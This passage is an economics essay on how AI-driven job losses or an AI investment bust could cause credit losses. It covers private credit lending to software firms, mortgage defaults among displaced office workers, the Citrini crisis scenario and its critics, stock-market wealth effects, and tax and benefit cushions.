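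In November 2026, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, though prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made recent falls worse by cutting their borrowing, but the effects on other markets were small. It warns that in a larger fall, funds could also sell government bonds to raise cash, which would push up borrowing costs across the economy. Hedge fund borrowing in the United States is at its highest since the Federal Reserve's data began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for most of it.

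### When lenders lose because AI succeeds

Private credit funds have also lent heavily to software companies, whose steady subscription income seemed to make them safe borrowers. These loans could become riskier if AI makes it cheap for customers to build their own software or for new competitors to copy existing products.

Suppose a software company earns $100 million a year in revenue and $30 million in profit before interest. It owes $180 million at 10 percent, so it pays $18 million a year in interest. If it loses a fifth of its revenue to AI and its expenses stay the same, its profit before interest falls to $10 million and it can't pay the interest. The lender can recover little, because the company's main assets are its code and its customers, and AI has made both less valuable.

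Private credit funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology firms in five years, to about 15 percent of their loans, according to the BIS. These loans are larger than loans to other industries, but their interest rates and repayment periods are similar. The lenders don't seem to have charged extra for the risk that AI makes their borrowers obsolete. Many software companies have also borrowed from several funds at once, so one company's failure would hurt several lenders.

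Losses on software loans alone would probably not bring down these funds. If a fifth of the software loans, which make up 15 percent of the funds' lending, defaulted and the funds recovered half of each loan, they would lose 1.5 percent of their total lending. A fund that had borrowed as much as its investors put in would lose 3 percent of its investors' money, less than it earns in interest in a normal year. If half of the software loans defaulted and the fund recovered only 30 percent of each, its investors would lose about 10 percent of their money.

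Cheap AI models that needed little computing power could hurt a fund that lends to both software firms and data centres, by replacing the software and leaving the data centres half empty. This risk may be easy to miss, because it seems that AI would have to succeed to hurt software firms and disappoint to hurt data centres.

### Why lenders may be able to cope

The companies with the largest commitments are among the most profitable in the world. The Federal Reserve notes that hyperscalers' strong cash flow limited how much they needed to borrow, at least until this year. These companies could cut spending sharply and still repay their bonds. Publicly traded AI debt is about 3.5 percent of US GDP, while subprime mortgages were about 9 percent in 2007 and were owed by much weaker borrowers.

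Banks are also in a better position than in 2007. The Federal Reserve puts US banks' capital near its highest recorded levels. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, including loans to electricity companies and the technology giants. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and the banks recovered half of that amount, they would lose $50 billion, roughly a fifth of what US banks earn in a year.

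Heavy borrowing has not disturbed the bond market much so far. In a letter to members of the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote that hyperscalers' bonds had only small and temporary effects on other companies' borrowing in euros, and no significant effect on government bond yields. But she expects such borrowing to grow substantially and spread to more kinds of company.

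The main reason to doubt these reassurances is that much of the debt is hard to see. The Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that complicated deals make it harder for investors to tell who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). In 2007 and 2008, lenders who couldn't tell which banks held bad mortgages stopped lending to nearly all of them. The hyperscalers' cash also protects outside lenders only while the hyperscalers keep their contracts, and exit clauses let them protect their own finances by leaving those lenders with the losses.

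The known amounts suggest that the largest banks could absorb an AI bust. It would be more dangerous for private credit funds, insurers with large stakes in them, and the smaller companies that depend on the funds for loans.

### Where concentration comes in

This debt would be a risk even if income and wealth were spread equally, but concentration could add to the risk by increasing the supply of money to lend. Mian and his co-authors traced the savings of the rich into mortgages and government debt. AI bonds and private credit funds are now obvious places for those savings, and lenders with too much money tend to accept worse terms. But nobody has yet traced AI debt to the savings of the rich in the same way, and insurers and pension funds also invest the savings of middle-income people. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which suggests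 companies' demand for money has recently grown faster than the supply of savings.

Concentration and debt may also share a cause. Investors and hyperscalers who expect a few companies to take most of the profits from AI have a reason to borrow heavily to be among the winners. If they are right, income becomes more concentrated and lenders to the losing companies take the losses. If competition instead passes the gains to customers, most of the companies that invested will have spent too much.

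## Defaults when salaried borrowers lose their jobs

Household loans are at risk if AI succeeds, because borrowers would lose their salaries, whereas loans to data-centre builders are at risk mainly if it disappoints. Many of the people losing their salaries would be well-paid office workers with excellent credit records, whom lenders count among their safest customers.

In the years before 2008, lenders gave many mortgages to people who could not afford them from the start, often without checking their incomes or with low early payments that later jumped. Today a lender sets the interest rate using an applicant's salary, other debts and repayment record, but these don't show how long the salary will last. The lender expects some borrowers to lose their jobs at different times and most of them to find similar work within months. If AI replaced most of an occupation, its workers would lose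 their jobs at around the same time and struggle to find similar work.

For example, a product manager earning $180,000 a year who borrows $600,000 over 30 years at 6.5 percent interest pays about $45,500 a year, a quarter of her salary, which most lenders would accept. If AI replaces her and the best job she can find pays $45,000, her mortgage payments will exceed her salary.

### Why people stop paying

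Economists have long argued about how much mortgage default depends on the borrower's income and how much on the value of the house. A borrower who owes more than her house is worth is "underwater", or has negative equity. She might stop paying simply because the house is a bad investment, or because she has lost her job, fallen ill or divorced and can't afford the payments. Or she might default only when both problems occur together.

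*Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) separates the causes of default among underwater borrowers in the years around the Great Recession.

| Cause of default | Earlier estimates | Ganong and Noel |
|---|---|---|
| Negative equity alone | 30–70% | 6% |
| A life event alone, such as losing a job | none | 70% |
| Both together | 30–70% | 24% |

One study linked mortgage records to JPMorgan Chase bank accounts for 3.2 million borrowers to measure each household's income in the months before it missed three payments. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on the income a borrower reported when taking out the loan, or on the local unemployment rate. Neither reliably shows what has happened to a particular family's income, so the earlier studies understated the role of job loss in defaults.

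Ganong and Noel compared underwater defaulters with defaulters whose houses were worth more than their loans to estimate how many underwater borrowers had defaulted by choice. Defaulters with equity had no reason to walk away, so an adverse life event must have caused their defaults. Suppose their income fell by an average of 20 percent before they defaulted, while the income of underwater borrowers who kept paying did not change. If underwater defaulters also lost 20 percent, life events caused all their defaults, whereas a 10 percent loss would mean life events caused about half. In the data, the incomes of the two groups of defaulters fell by almost the same amount. Ganong and Noel found little sign of default by choice until borrowers owed more than twice what their houses were worth.

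The finding means that borrowers who lose pay because of AI can default even where house prices hold up. People with plenty of equity default too, because a house takes time to sell and banks are reluctant to lend against it to someone without a job. *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?* (Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer model that also explains why so few underwater borrowers walk away, and supports helping borrowers by lowering their payments.

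Most people who lose a job keep paying their loans from savings, benefits or a partner's salary. Ganong and Noel started with people who had defaulted and looked back at their incomes, so their results don't show how likely someone is to default after losing a job. They cite research by Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer showing that default among the unemployed depends heavily on how much cash they have.

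### What the defaults would cost a bank

House prices matter more for the size of the lender's loss. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of mortgages and 4 percent of them, or $40 billion, default. If the bank loses 20 percent of each defaulted loan, it loses $8 billion. If house prices have fallen further and it loses 35 percent, it loses $14 billion.

The share of a mortgage that the lender loses in a default depends on the buyer's deposit. The table shows the losses on a $500,000 house, assuming that legal costs, unpaid interest and the discount for a quick sale add up to a fifth of its normal price.

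| Buyer's deposit | Loss if prices are unchanged | Loss if prices fall 20% | Loss if prices fall 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% of the loan | 29% | 42% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 13% |

Large US banks now have capital equal to about 13 percent of their risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts safer loans at less than their full value, according to *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026), by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser to Barack Obama. US rules count most ordinary mortgages at half, so the bank in the example would have about $65 billion of capital behind its mortgages. A loss of $8 billion would use up 12 percent of that capital, and a loss of $14 billion would use up 22 percent. At the higher loss rate, nearly 19 percent of the bank's borrowers would have to default to use up all of it.

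Furman notes that before 2008, some firms holding risky mortgage assets had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own money, much of it overnight. With borrowing at 30 times capital, $1,000 billion of loans would have had about $33 billion of capital behind them, and a $14 billion loss would probably have frightened off the overnight lenders.

Unsecured debt causes larger losses for its size. If 10 percent of a $100 billion credit-card portfolio defaults and the bank recovers a fifth of the defaulted balances, it loses $8 billion, the same as it would lose on a $1 trillion mortgage portfolio in the milder case. US households owe about a tenth as much on cards as on mortgages, so card losses could match mortgage losses in a recession that left house prices mostly intact.

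Government-backed companies such as Fannie Mae guarantee most US mortgages, so taxpayers could end up bearing many of the losses. But the guarantees don't cover very large loans, known as jumbo loans, which go mainly to high earners. Banks keep many of these loans on their books.

### How much AI-exposed workers owe

Nobody seems to have measured how much of this debt is owed by people in jobs that AI could do. The best indirect evidence is that high earners hold more of the exposed jobs, as Rockall and her co-authors found in Britain, and also have larger mortgages. If exposed workers owed half of the $13.4 trillion of US mortgages and defaulted on 4 percent of that, the losses would be about $54 billion at a 20 percent loss rate and $94 billion at 35 percent. Even the larger loss is less than half of what US banks earn in a year, and the banks would bear only part of it.

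Martin (2026), in *Mortgage belt suburbs most exposed to AI job risk*, reports that FoundIt, a property research firm, identified hundreds of Australian suburbs where AI-related job cuts and stalled wages could coincide with heavy mortgage debt. The most exposed borrowers were office workers with small deposits. This is thin evidence, since it identifies where trouble might start but doesn't show that anyone has fallen behind on a mortgage because of AI.

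So far, most borrowers behind on payments in the United States are not those AI threatens most. Late payments rose to 4.8 percent of household debt in late 2025, an increase that Bloomberg's *US Consumer Delinquencies Jump to Highest in Almost a Decade* (2026) attributes to low-income and young borrowers. They barely changed in the first half of 2026, according to KPMG's *Household balance sheets generally stable* (2026). Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that mortgage arrears are still low by long-term standards but have risen steadily for several years, and that people with strong credit records hold most mortgage debt.

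Student loans look much worse. The National Association of Home Builders (2026) reports that 10.3 percent of balances were at least 90 days late in the first quarter of 2026, and that 2.6 million federal borrowers defaulted in that quarter. The timing points to the end of the pandemic payment pause, after which the government resumed collecting and reporting missed payments. That would have produced a wave of defaults without AI. Recent graduates are also the workers most likely to have been hurt by AI already, since employers seem to have slowed their hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but the end of the pause will make any effect of AI hard to find in these figures. The federal government owns most of the loans, so defaults would hurt the borrowers and the budget much more than the banks.

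Hiring in France follows a similar pattern. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people have fallen further since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do more of the work, but departures have also fallen further, and firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as others. That is reassuring for lenders in the short run, because people who keep their jobs keep paying their mortgages. But anyone who does lose a job will find fewer openings.

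Banks have begun to take AI into account when they assess the credit risk of companies. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) examines banks' estimates of default risk for private firms in four large euro area countries. After ChatGPT appeared, banks cut the estimated risk by about 5 percent for firms in industries highly exposed to AI. The cut was smaller for firms that rely heavily on labour. The study doesn't cover households. If AI makes a firm safer by letting it employ fewer people, the bank may also have lent to the people who lose their jobs, and those loans would become riskier.

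### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of how office layoffs could become a credit crisis is a fictional memo dated June 2028. The investment research firm Citrini published it on 22 February 2026 as *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, and it became known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini presents it as a scenario, not a prediction. It is useful because it connects the steps that could lead from layoffs to a crisis.

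In the scenario, AI becomes good enough at writing software that companies threaten to build their own, which forces software suppliers to cut prices and staff. Other firms also lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI, which makes further layoffs possible. Former professionals take lower-paid service jobs and push down wages there. By mid-2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. The labour share has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years, or 2.5 points a year, which is slower than in the extreme scenario of Korinek and his co-authors but faster than in their middle one.

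The credit losses start with private credit funds that have lent to software companies. Much of the money in these funds is ordinary people's retirement savings, invested through life insurers that the fund managers own. The managers say they can wait out the losses because their investors can't withdraw. But when regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against these loans, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a market that is already falling.

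Mortgage arrears come last in Citrini's scenario. High earners who lose their jobs spend their savings, draw on home-equity credit lines and take money out of their pensions, so they hardly miss a payment for two or three quarters. Arrears then rise in the cities with the most technology and finance jobs, and house prices fall by 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin. Citrini writes that, unlike the mortgages of 2008, "the loans were good on day one". By the end of the scenario there has been a stock market crash, a recession and a crisis in private credit, but mortgage arrears are well below their 2008 level and a mortgage crisis is still only a threat.

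On the next trading day, 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 percent (Choe, 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*). Some companies that do badly in the memo fell further. DoorDash, a food delivery company, lost 6.6 percent, and Visa, American Express and Apollo also fell (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But President Trump had just raised new tariffs to 15 percent, and a security tool from Anthropic had been hurting cybersecurity shares. Fortune (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which described the memo as one of several factors, and a Financial Times writer who thought shares were expensive and investors had been looking for a reason to sell. The episode is better evidence of investors' nervousness than of anything about mortgages.

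### What the critics said

Two days after the memo, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarises in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight's main objection is to the speed of change that Citrini assumes. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Daily use of AI at work was stable, and advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11 percent on a year earlier. He also argues that replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take far more computing power, and that the rising price of that power would make people cheaper for many tasks.

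Slow adoption of AI would protect borrowers considerably, because employers could shrink departments as people retired and households would have years to pay down debt. The argument about computing costs is weaker, because the price of using AI has been falling fast. Figures on job advertisements from early 2026 can't show what will happen in 2028.

Flight also argues that AI would lower prices, so the same pay would buy more. Josh Barro, a journalist, makes a similar point in *Good Things Are Good*. With unemployment at 10.2 percent, most people would still have jobs, and a couple who both work as nurses would pay less for services while earning the same salaries. Barro finds it implausible that higher productivity would cause a financial crash. This is a strong objection to predictions that demand would fall across the whole economy. It is a weaker objection to predictions of losses for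 lenders, because the nurses' gains don't help the laid-off product manager pay her mortgage.

Flight expects new kinds of work to appear, as they have after earlier technologies. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour work week by now. He was right about productivity but underestimated how much more people would want to buy. Lichtenberg's article cites a counterexample, the "Engels' pause", which is the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades in early industrial Britain when output per person rose but wages did not. New jobs that take twenty years to appear would not help a laid-off borrower make next month's loan payment. The Carnegie Endowment lists the speed of job creation among the main disagreements between experts on AI and work.

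Other economists think governments and central banks would step in. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks AI probably won't crash the economy and that policymakers would know what to do if it did. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), argues that the Federal Reserve could still raise spending. In Citrini's story, however, rate cuts help the banks but don't replace lost salaries, and tax revenue falls just as more people need support. In the IMF's scenario exercise, Barhoumi and colleagues expect job losses to come earlier if firms adopt AI very quickly, and they also warn that benefits tied to past employment may work less well.

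The critics mostly dispute the predicted crash, and some take the job losses seriously. By July, nearly 2,000 people, including Cowen, Furman and Paul Krugman, had signed a statement that AI could bring large-scale job displacement within ten years, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

Furman thinks crises start with assets that everyone believes are completely safe, so he takes comfort from how nervous lenders to AI companies are. By the same reasoning, mortgages to salaried professionals would be a greater concern, because few people are nervous about them.

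### What would limit the losses

American households can absorb a loss of income better than they could in 2008. Their debt payments take about 11 percent of their income, down from 16 percent, according to Furman. Homeowners who bought years ago have usually paid off part of the loan and gained from rising prices, so if they lose their jobs they can sell the house, repay the bank and keep the difference. Recent buyers with small deposits are in a worse position, particularly in cities where many of their neighbours do the same kind of work and would be selling at the same time.

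Unemployment insurance replaces a much smaller share of a high salary than of a low one. Most US states pay it for up to 26 weeks and cap the weekly amount. A cap of $600 a week would replace only 17 percent of the product manager's old pay and cover about two thirds of her mortgage payment.

Lenders can also offer forbearance, which lets borrowers stop paying for a while. In April 2020 US unemployment reached nearly 15 percent, but arrears fell because of forbearance and government support, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Delinquency Rates Normalize While Credit Card and Student Loan Stress Worsens* (2026). Most people who had lost their jobs soon went back to them. Forbearance works less well if the old salary never returns. A year without payments would add about $45,500 to what the product manager owes. Even if her lender then cut the interest rate to 3 percent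 and spread the larger debt over 40 years, she would pay about $27,700 a year out of an income of $45,000. Her realistic choice is to sell, and forbearance mainly gives her time to do it without a forced sale.

Different limits on lending help in different ways. Britain restricts the number of mortgages of 4.5 times income or more. At 5 percent interest over 30 years, a mortgage of 4.5 times income takes 29 percent of a borrower's pre-tax pay, or 43 percent after a pay cut of a third. The borrower may just manage that, but the limit can't protect someone who loses the whole salary. A required deposit doesn't make default much less likely after a job loss, but it reduces what the lender loses. In WTOP's *If AI replaces white-collar workers* (2026), one specialist suggested that lenders might ask for larger deposits from people in occupations exposed to AI, while another doubted that a rise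 in unemployment would change how lenders compare debts with income.

### How fast unemployment would have to rise

A rough calculation shows when these protections would run out. Suppose borrowers can keep paying for nine months after losing a job, from savings and benefits, and default if they have not found similar pay by then. If s is the share of borrowers who lose their jobs in a year, and h is the chance of finding a comparable job in any month, the share who default is

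d = s × (1 − h)^9

The table applies this to the bank with $1,000 billion of mortgages and $65 billion of capital, assuming it loses 35 percent of each defaulted loan. If 4 percent of the mortgages default, the bank loses $14 billion, and if 9.3 percent default, it loses half its capital.

| Monthly chance of finding a comparable job | Still without one after nine months | Yearly job losses that cost $14 billion | Yearly job losses that cost half the capital |
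|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 53% of borrowers | impossible |
| 10% | 39% | 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 63% | 6% | 15% |

If borrowers find new jobs at about the normal rate (top row), no plausible wave of layoffs would threaten the bank. The danger depends on how long they go without comparable work. In the lower two rows, the share of borrowers without comparable work would have to rise by 5 or 6 percentage points within a year for the bank to lose $14 billion, and by 11 to 14 points for it to lose half its capital. For comparison, the total US unemployment rate rose by about 5 points in the two years after December 2007. The official rate would understate the problem if many people took much worse jobs, because a product manager who becomes a taxi driver still counts as employed.

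In Citrini's scenario, unemployment rises by about 6 percentage points in a little over two years. If mortgage borrowers lost their jobs at the same rate as everyone else and took as long to find new ones as in the lower two rows, about 3 percent of them would default each year. That would cost the bank roughly $11 billion a year if house prices fell by 35 percent, or about $3 billion if they fell by 10 percent, as Citrini imagines in the worst-hit cities. Losses would roughly double if borrowers lost their jobs at twice the average rate, which is possible if AI mainly replaces well-paid office workers.

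These figures probably overstate mortgage losses, because they assume that nobody sells in time or has a partner who can pay. But they leave out losses on credit card, office and business loans in the same recession. A large bank with many kinds of borrower would probably be able to absorb the losses with its capital and profits. A smaller bank that lent mainly to technology workers in one city would have much less protection, since its customers' salaries and house values could fall together.

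## How well an unequal economy absorbs a shock

Lenders' losses depend partly on how far a shock spreads. If laid-off office workers stop eating out, restaurants lay off staff whose work AI can't do, and those people may miss loan payments too. Household savings, government budgets and lower interest rates can interrupt this spread by letting people spend more than they currently earn.

Income concentration affects how well the economy absorbs a shock whether AI succeeds or disappoints. If AI succeeds, the outcome depends on how much the people who lose wages have saved. If it disappoints and share prices fall, the outcome depends on how much shareholders, who are mostly rich, cut their spending.

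### Households with little savings

Suppose two families each spend $4,500 a month, and both take in only $2,500 a month for six months. One has $30,000 in the bank, so it can draw $2,000 a month, live as before and still have $18,000 left. The other has $600 in the bank, which adds $100 a month. Unless it can borrow, it has to cut its spending by 42 percent.

Families who keep their jobs may also cut their spending. If they have little saved and their employer is laying off colleagues, they have good reason to start putting money aside.

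*Macroeconomics and Household Heterogeneity* (Krueger, Mitman and Perri, 2016) studied both effects with a survey that followed the same American households through the 2007–2009 recession. Among households headed by someone aged 25 to 60, the poorest two fifths by wealth owned almost nothing in 2006 but did 23.7 percent of the spending.

From 2004–2006 to 2006–2010, annual income growth for the poorest fifth slowed by only 0.7 percentage points. Their annual spending growth slowed by 6.5 points, from 7.1 to 0.6 percent, mostly because they saved more. Among the richest fifth, slower income growth accounts for about half of the slowdown in spending.

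Krueger and his co-authors then built a model economy in which households save in case they lose their jobs. They put versions with different distributions of wealth through the same fall in productivity, which cuts output by 6 percent. The second and third versions in the table each change one thing about the first, and each later version adds one feature to the version in the row above.

| Version of the model | Wealth share of bottom 40% | Wealth share of top 1% | Fall in consumption |
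|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is the only risk | 18.6% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Same, with a much richer top 1 percent | 13.6% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment risk and lasting differences in pay | 2.9% | 11.2% | 2.5% |
| Retirement added | 3.1% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| Differences in patience added | 2.7% | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Unemployment benefits worth half of pay added | 1.5% | 14.2% | 2.4% |

In the last row, which is the closest to the real United States, consumption falls by 2.4 percent, about a quarter more than in the first row, where wealth is spread fairly evenly.

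Making the top 1 percent six times as wealthy hardly changes how far consumption falls in a recession. Rich households adjust their spending smoothly, so it matters little how wealth is divided among them. The fall is much larger when two fifths of households have almost no savings, but according to Krueger and colleagues, this happens only if those households also raise their saving sharply when the recession arrives, as the poorest did after 2006.

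In all these versions, inequality changes how much people consume but hardly changes how much the economy produces, because whatever households don't spend goes into investment. This assumption poorly describes a slump in which companies lose customers and stop investing, so the extra half point of lost consumption probably understates the harm.

After a wave of AI layoffs, the savings of well-paid workers might delay the fall in their spending by some months, but the waiters and shop assistants who depend on that spending mostly have no such savings.

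Low earners have had little chance to build a savings cushion. Liberty Street Economics reports that prices have risen faster than average for the lowest-income households. Moody's Analytics, a research firm, finds that spending by the bottom 80 percent has barely outpaced prices since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).

### Households with large reserves

Income concentration can also make spending steadier. Suppose the top fifth of households receive half of all income and cut their spending by 20 cents for each dollar of income they lose, while everyone else cuts 70 cents. If a recession lowers every income by 5 percent, spending falls by 2.25 percent of total income. If the top fifth received 60 percent of income, spending would fall by only 2 percent, because more of the loss would fall on people who could absorb it without cutting their spending much.

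But with less income, the other households would probably save less. If that made them cut 85 cents per dollar instead of 70, spending would fall by 2.3 percent, and the advantage would be gone.

The rich also may not use their reserves. In the survey that Krueger and his co-authors used, households in the top fifth by wealth in 2006 cut their spending by 3.5 percent a year up to 2010, more than any other group. They could have afforded to keep spending as before, but their net worth was falling by about 5 percent a year. Some of the fall reflects people who had been unusually rich in 2006 and would have slipped back anyway.

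### Spending that depends on share prices

People spend part of the gain when their shares rise in value and cut back after losses, which economists call the wealth effect. It is hard to measure because share prices fall when investors expect bad times, and bad times also reduce spending for other reasons.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided this problem by comparing US counties. They used the dividends on residents' tax returns to estimate how much stock each county owned, and adjusted for retirement accounts. Then they checked whether counties with more stock grew faster after the stock market rose. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affects all counties equally.

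Each extra $100 of stock wealth raised a county's total wages by about $2.18 after seven quarters. Employment rose in home building and in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants. It did not rise in businesses that sell mainly to the rest of the country, which suggests that local shareholders caused the increase by spending more. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors calculate that a household spends about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

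US households own roughly $60 trillion of shares. If AI disappointed investors and share prices fell by a third, households would lose about $20 trillion. The table shows how much less they would spend at three estimates of the wealth effect.

| Spending per dollar of stock wealth | Fall in yearly spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.18 cents | $240 billion | 0.7% |
| 3.2 cents | $640 billion | 2.0% |
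| 6 cents | $1,200 billion | 3.8% |

The lowest figure comes from a 2025 note by Federal Reserve staff, which the consultancy RSM cites. The highest is the upper end of older estimates from national data. The county-level estimate is the most convincing of the three because it addresses cause and effect directly, and it is close to what a study of Swedish households found.

A loss of 2 percent of output would be enough to turn slow growth into a recession, and that estimate excludes the work people would lose because shareholders were buying less. When Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors include these effects, a 20 percent change in share prices changes the national wage bill by at least 1.7 percent and hours worked by at least 0.7 percent within two years, if the central bank does nothing. The BIS (2026) expects a crash to reduce spending more than past crashes did, because households now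 own far more stock relative to their income.

Ordinary stock market falls matter much less. In mid-November 2026 the S&P 500 was about 5 percent below its recent high, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). If the drop lasted, it would lower spending by about $100 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of output.

Concentrated ownership probably makes the wealth effect smaller per dollar, since the rich tend to spend less of any gain. If a $20 trillion loss fell on middle-income savers instead, they would probably cut their spending more.

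### How much the top tenth spends

Estimates of the share of consumer spending done by the richest tenth of Americans differ by a factor of two. News reports often put it at nearly half. If that is right, the economy would depend heavily on a group whose wealth moves with the stock market.

| Estimate | Top tenth's share of spending | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics, 2025 | 45.8% | After-tax income minus estimated saving |
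| Official household survey, 2024 | 22.9% | Households report what they buy |
| Official experimental estimate, 2023 | 25.7% | Survey answers adjusted to match national totals |

*Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich 2026) explains that Moody's infers each income group's spending rather than observing it. Moody's uses Federal Reserve data on wealth and purchases of financial assets to estimate how much the group saves, then counts the rest of the group's income as spending. Any error in estimated saving therefore becomes an error in estimated spending. Until recently, Moody's also neglected the higher taxes that the rich pay, and correcting this brought its estimate down from 49.2 percent.

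Antoine Levy, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks even the lower number is too high. Most estimates put the top tenth's share of after-tax income between 30 and 37 percent, and high earners save more than others, so their share of spending should be smaller (Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The argument isn't quite conclusive, since rich people can also pay for purchases by selling shares or borrowing against them.

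The household survey has the opposite problem. It captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because the two cover different things. People also forget some of what they buy, and the richest households are the least willing to respond. A share of around 30 percent would be consistent with the objections to both methods, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

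The top tenth's share of consumer spending affects how an economy would handle a crash. If this group cut its spending by 10 percent, total consumer spending would fall by 2.3 percent on the survey's figure and by 4.6 percent on Moody's.

Economists also disagree about whether the share has risen. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, trusts the upward trend in the firm's data more than the level. But the experimental official estimate has barely moved since 2000, when it was 26.3 percent. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reports that Pantheon Macroeconomics, a consultancy, finds that the wealthiest households' share has been steady at around 40 percent for 25 years.

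Dallas Fed economists Hoham and Yang (2025), in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, used a version of Moody's method and found that the top fifth's share of consumption rose only from about 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent in the 2020s. They then simulated recessions under high and low concentration. In these scenarios, unemployment rises from 4 to 6 percent, the return on assets falls from 4 percent to zero for a year, or both happen together. Higher concentration made the simulated economy only slightly more fragile. However, the shocks resemble the mild recessions of 1991 and 2001, and a zero return is much less severe than a one-third fall in share prices.

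### How taxes and benefits cushion a loss

Government budgets soften a recession even if politicians do nothing. When people earn less, they pay less tax and more of them claim benefits, so their spending money falls by less than their earnings. Economists call these effects automatic stabilisers.

In the United States, a single worker earning $80,000 pays roughly $15,000 in federal income and payroll taxes and takes home $65,000. If he is out of work for a year and receives $600 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, he gets $15,600. His pay falls by $80,000 but his take-home income falls by about $49,000, so the government has absorbed 38 percent of the loss. For the product manager on $180,000 in the previous section, the share is about 34 percent, but most of that is tax she no longer owes, not money she can spend. She has only 12 percent of her old take-home pay to live on, compared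 with 24 percent for the first worker.

Unemployment benefits make a large difference to how far output falls after a shock. In a version of Krueger and his co-authors' model where weaker consumption lowers output, the initial fall in output was a percentage point smaller when benefits replaced half of lost pay than when they replaced a tenth. Benefits also discourage people from saving. Across versions of the model, adding benefits cut the wealth share of the bottom 40 percent from 2.7 to 1.5 percent, but consumption still fell by less than without them.

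An unexpected end to unemployment benefits is particularly harmful because people have not had time to save more. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI could face this if they counted on finding similar work within 26 weeks.

Automatic stabilisers do much less after a share-price crash. A shareholder owes tax on gains only when she sells, so a fall in the value of her shares doesn't lower her tax bill until then. The government still loses revenue, because people have fewer gains to cash in. US federal revenue from capital gains fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002. States such as California, which rely heavily on income tax from their richest residents, have to balance their budgets, so they may cut spending just as the economy weakens.

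### When wages shrink as a source of tax

Automatic stabilisers work best in a temporary recession, when the government can borrow while earnings are low and recover the money once people go back to work. If AI permanently moved income from workers to owners, the budget deficit would persist.

Governments usually collect more from a dollar of wages than from a dollar of profit. For illustration, assume tax rates of 25 percent on wages and 15 percent on profit. In the middle scenario of Korinek and his co-authors, the labour share falls from 60 to 56 percent, and the government would lose about 0.4 percent of output a year. In their extreme scenario, the share falls to 45 percent and the loss would be 1.5 percent. An economy 8 percent larger would make up even the second loss, so a country that grew quickly thanks to AI could still afford to help workers displaced by it. A country that mainly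 bought AI services from abroad would lose wage taxes, while much of the profit would be taxable in other countries.

Barhoumi and colleagues see this problem as most severe if companies adopt AI very fast. They recommend taxing economic rents, meaning profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. A government can in principle tax rents without discouraging useful investment, but it is hard to separate an AI company's rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. If a government simply raises corporate tax, companies can move profits to countries with lower rates.

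Taxing shareholders avoids part of that problem, because residents owe the tax no matter where the company reports its profit. The tax works poorly if shareholders never sell or can relabel their income, so Barhoumi and colleagues want safeguards against both. They also advise against crude "robot taxes", but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, because in their model competition drives firms to automate too much. The two groups disagree partly about whether a tax office could tell harmful automation from useful automation.

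Another proposal is to separate benefits from employment. Unemployment insurance depends on a person's past job, so it gives little to a graduate who never found one. It also assumes that people will soon return to similar work. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest payments that don't require a work history and that governments can expand quickly, along with wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job.

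If wage insurance covered half the gap for the product manager whose pay fell from $180,000 to $45,000, she would receive $67,500 a year, more than her mortgage payments. Paying the same amount to a million people would cost about 0.2 percent of US output. Many voters might object to paying former high earners more than most workers earn. A lower cap would make the scheme cheaper but protect fewer mortgages.

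A universal basic income would reach everyone, including people who fall outside every other scheme. Smaller targeted schemes often miss the people they are for, because the forms are complicated or claiming carries a stigma. The main disadvantage of a universal basic income is that paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 10 percent of output.

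### How much room public debt leaves

Governments can borrow to pay for support, and many have less room to do so than before the pandemic. The change in a government's debt as a share of output is roughly

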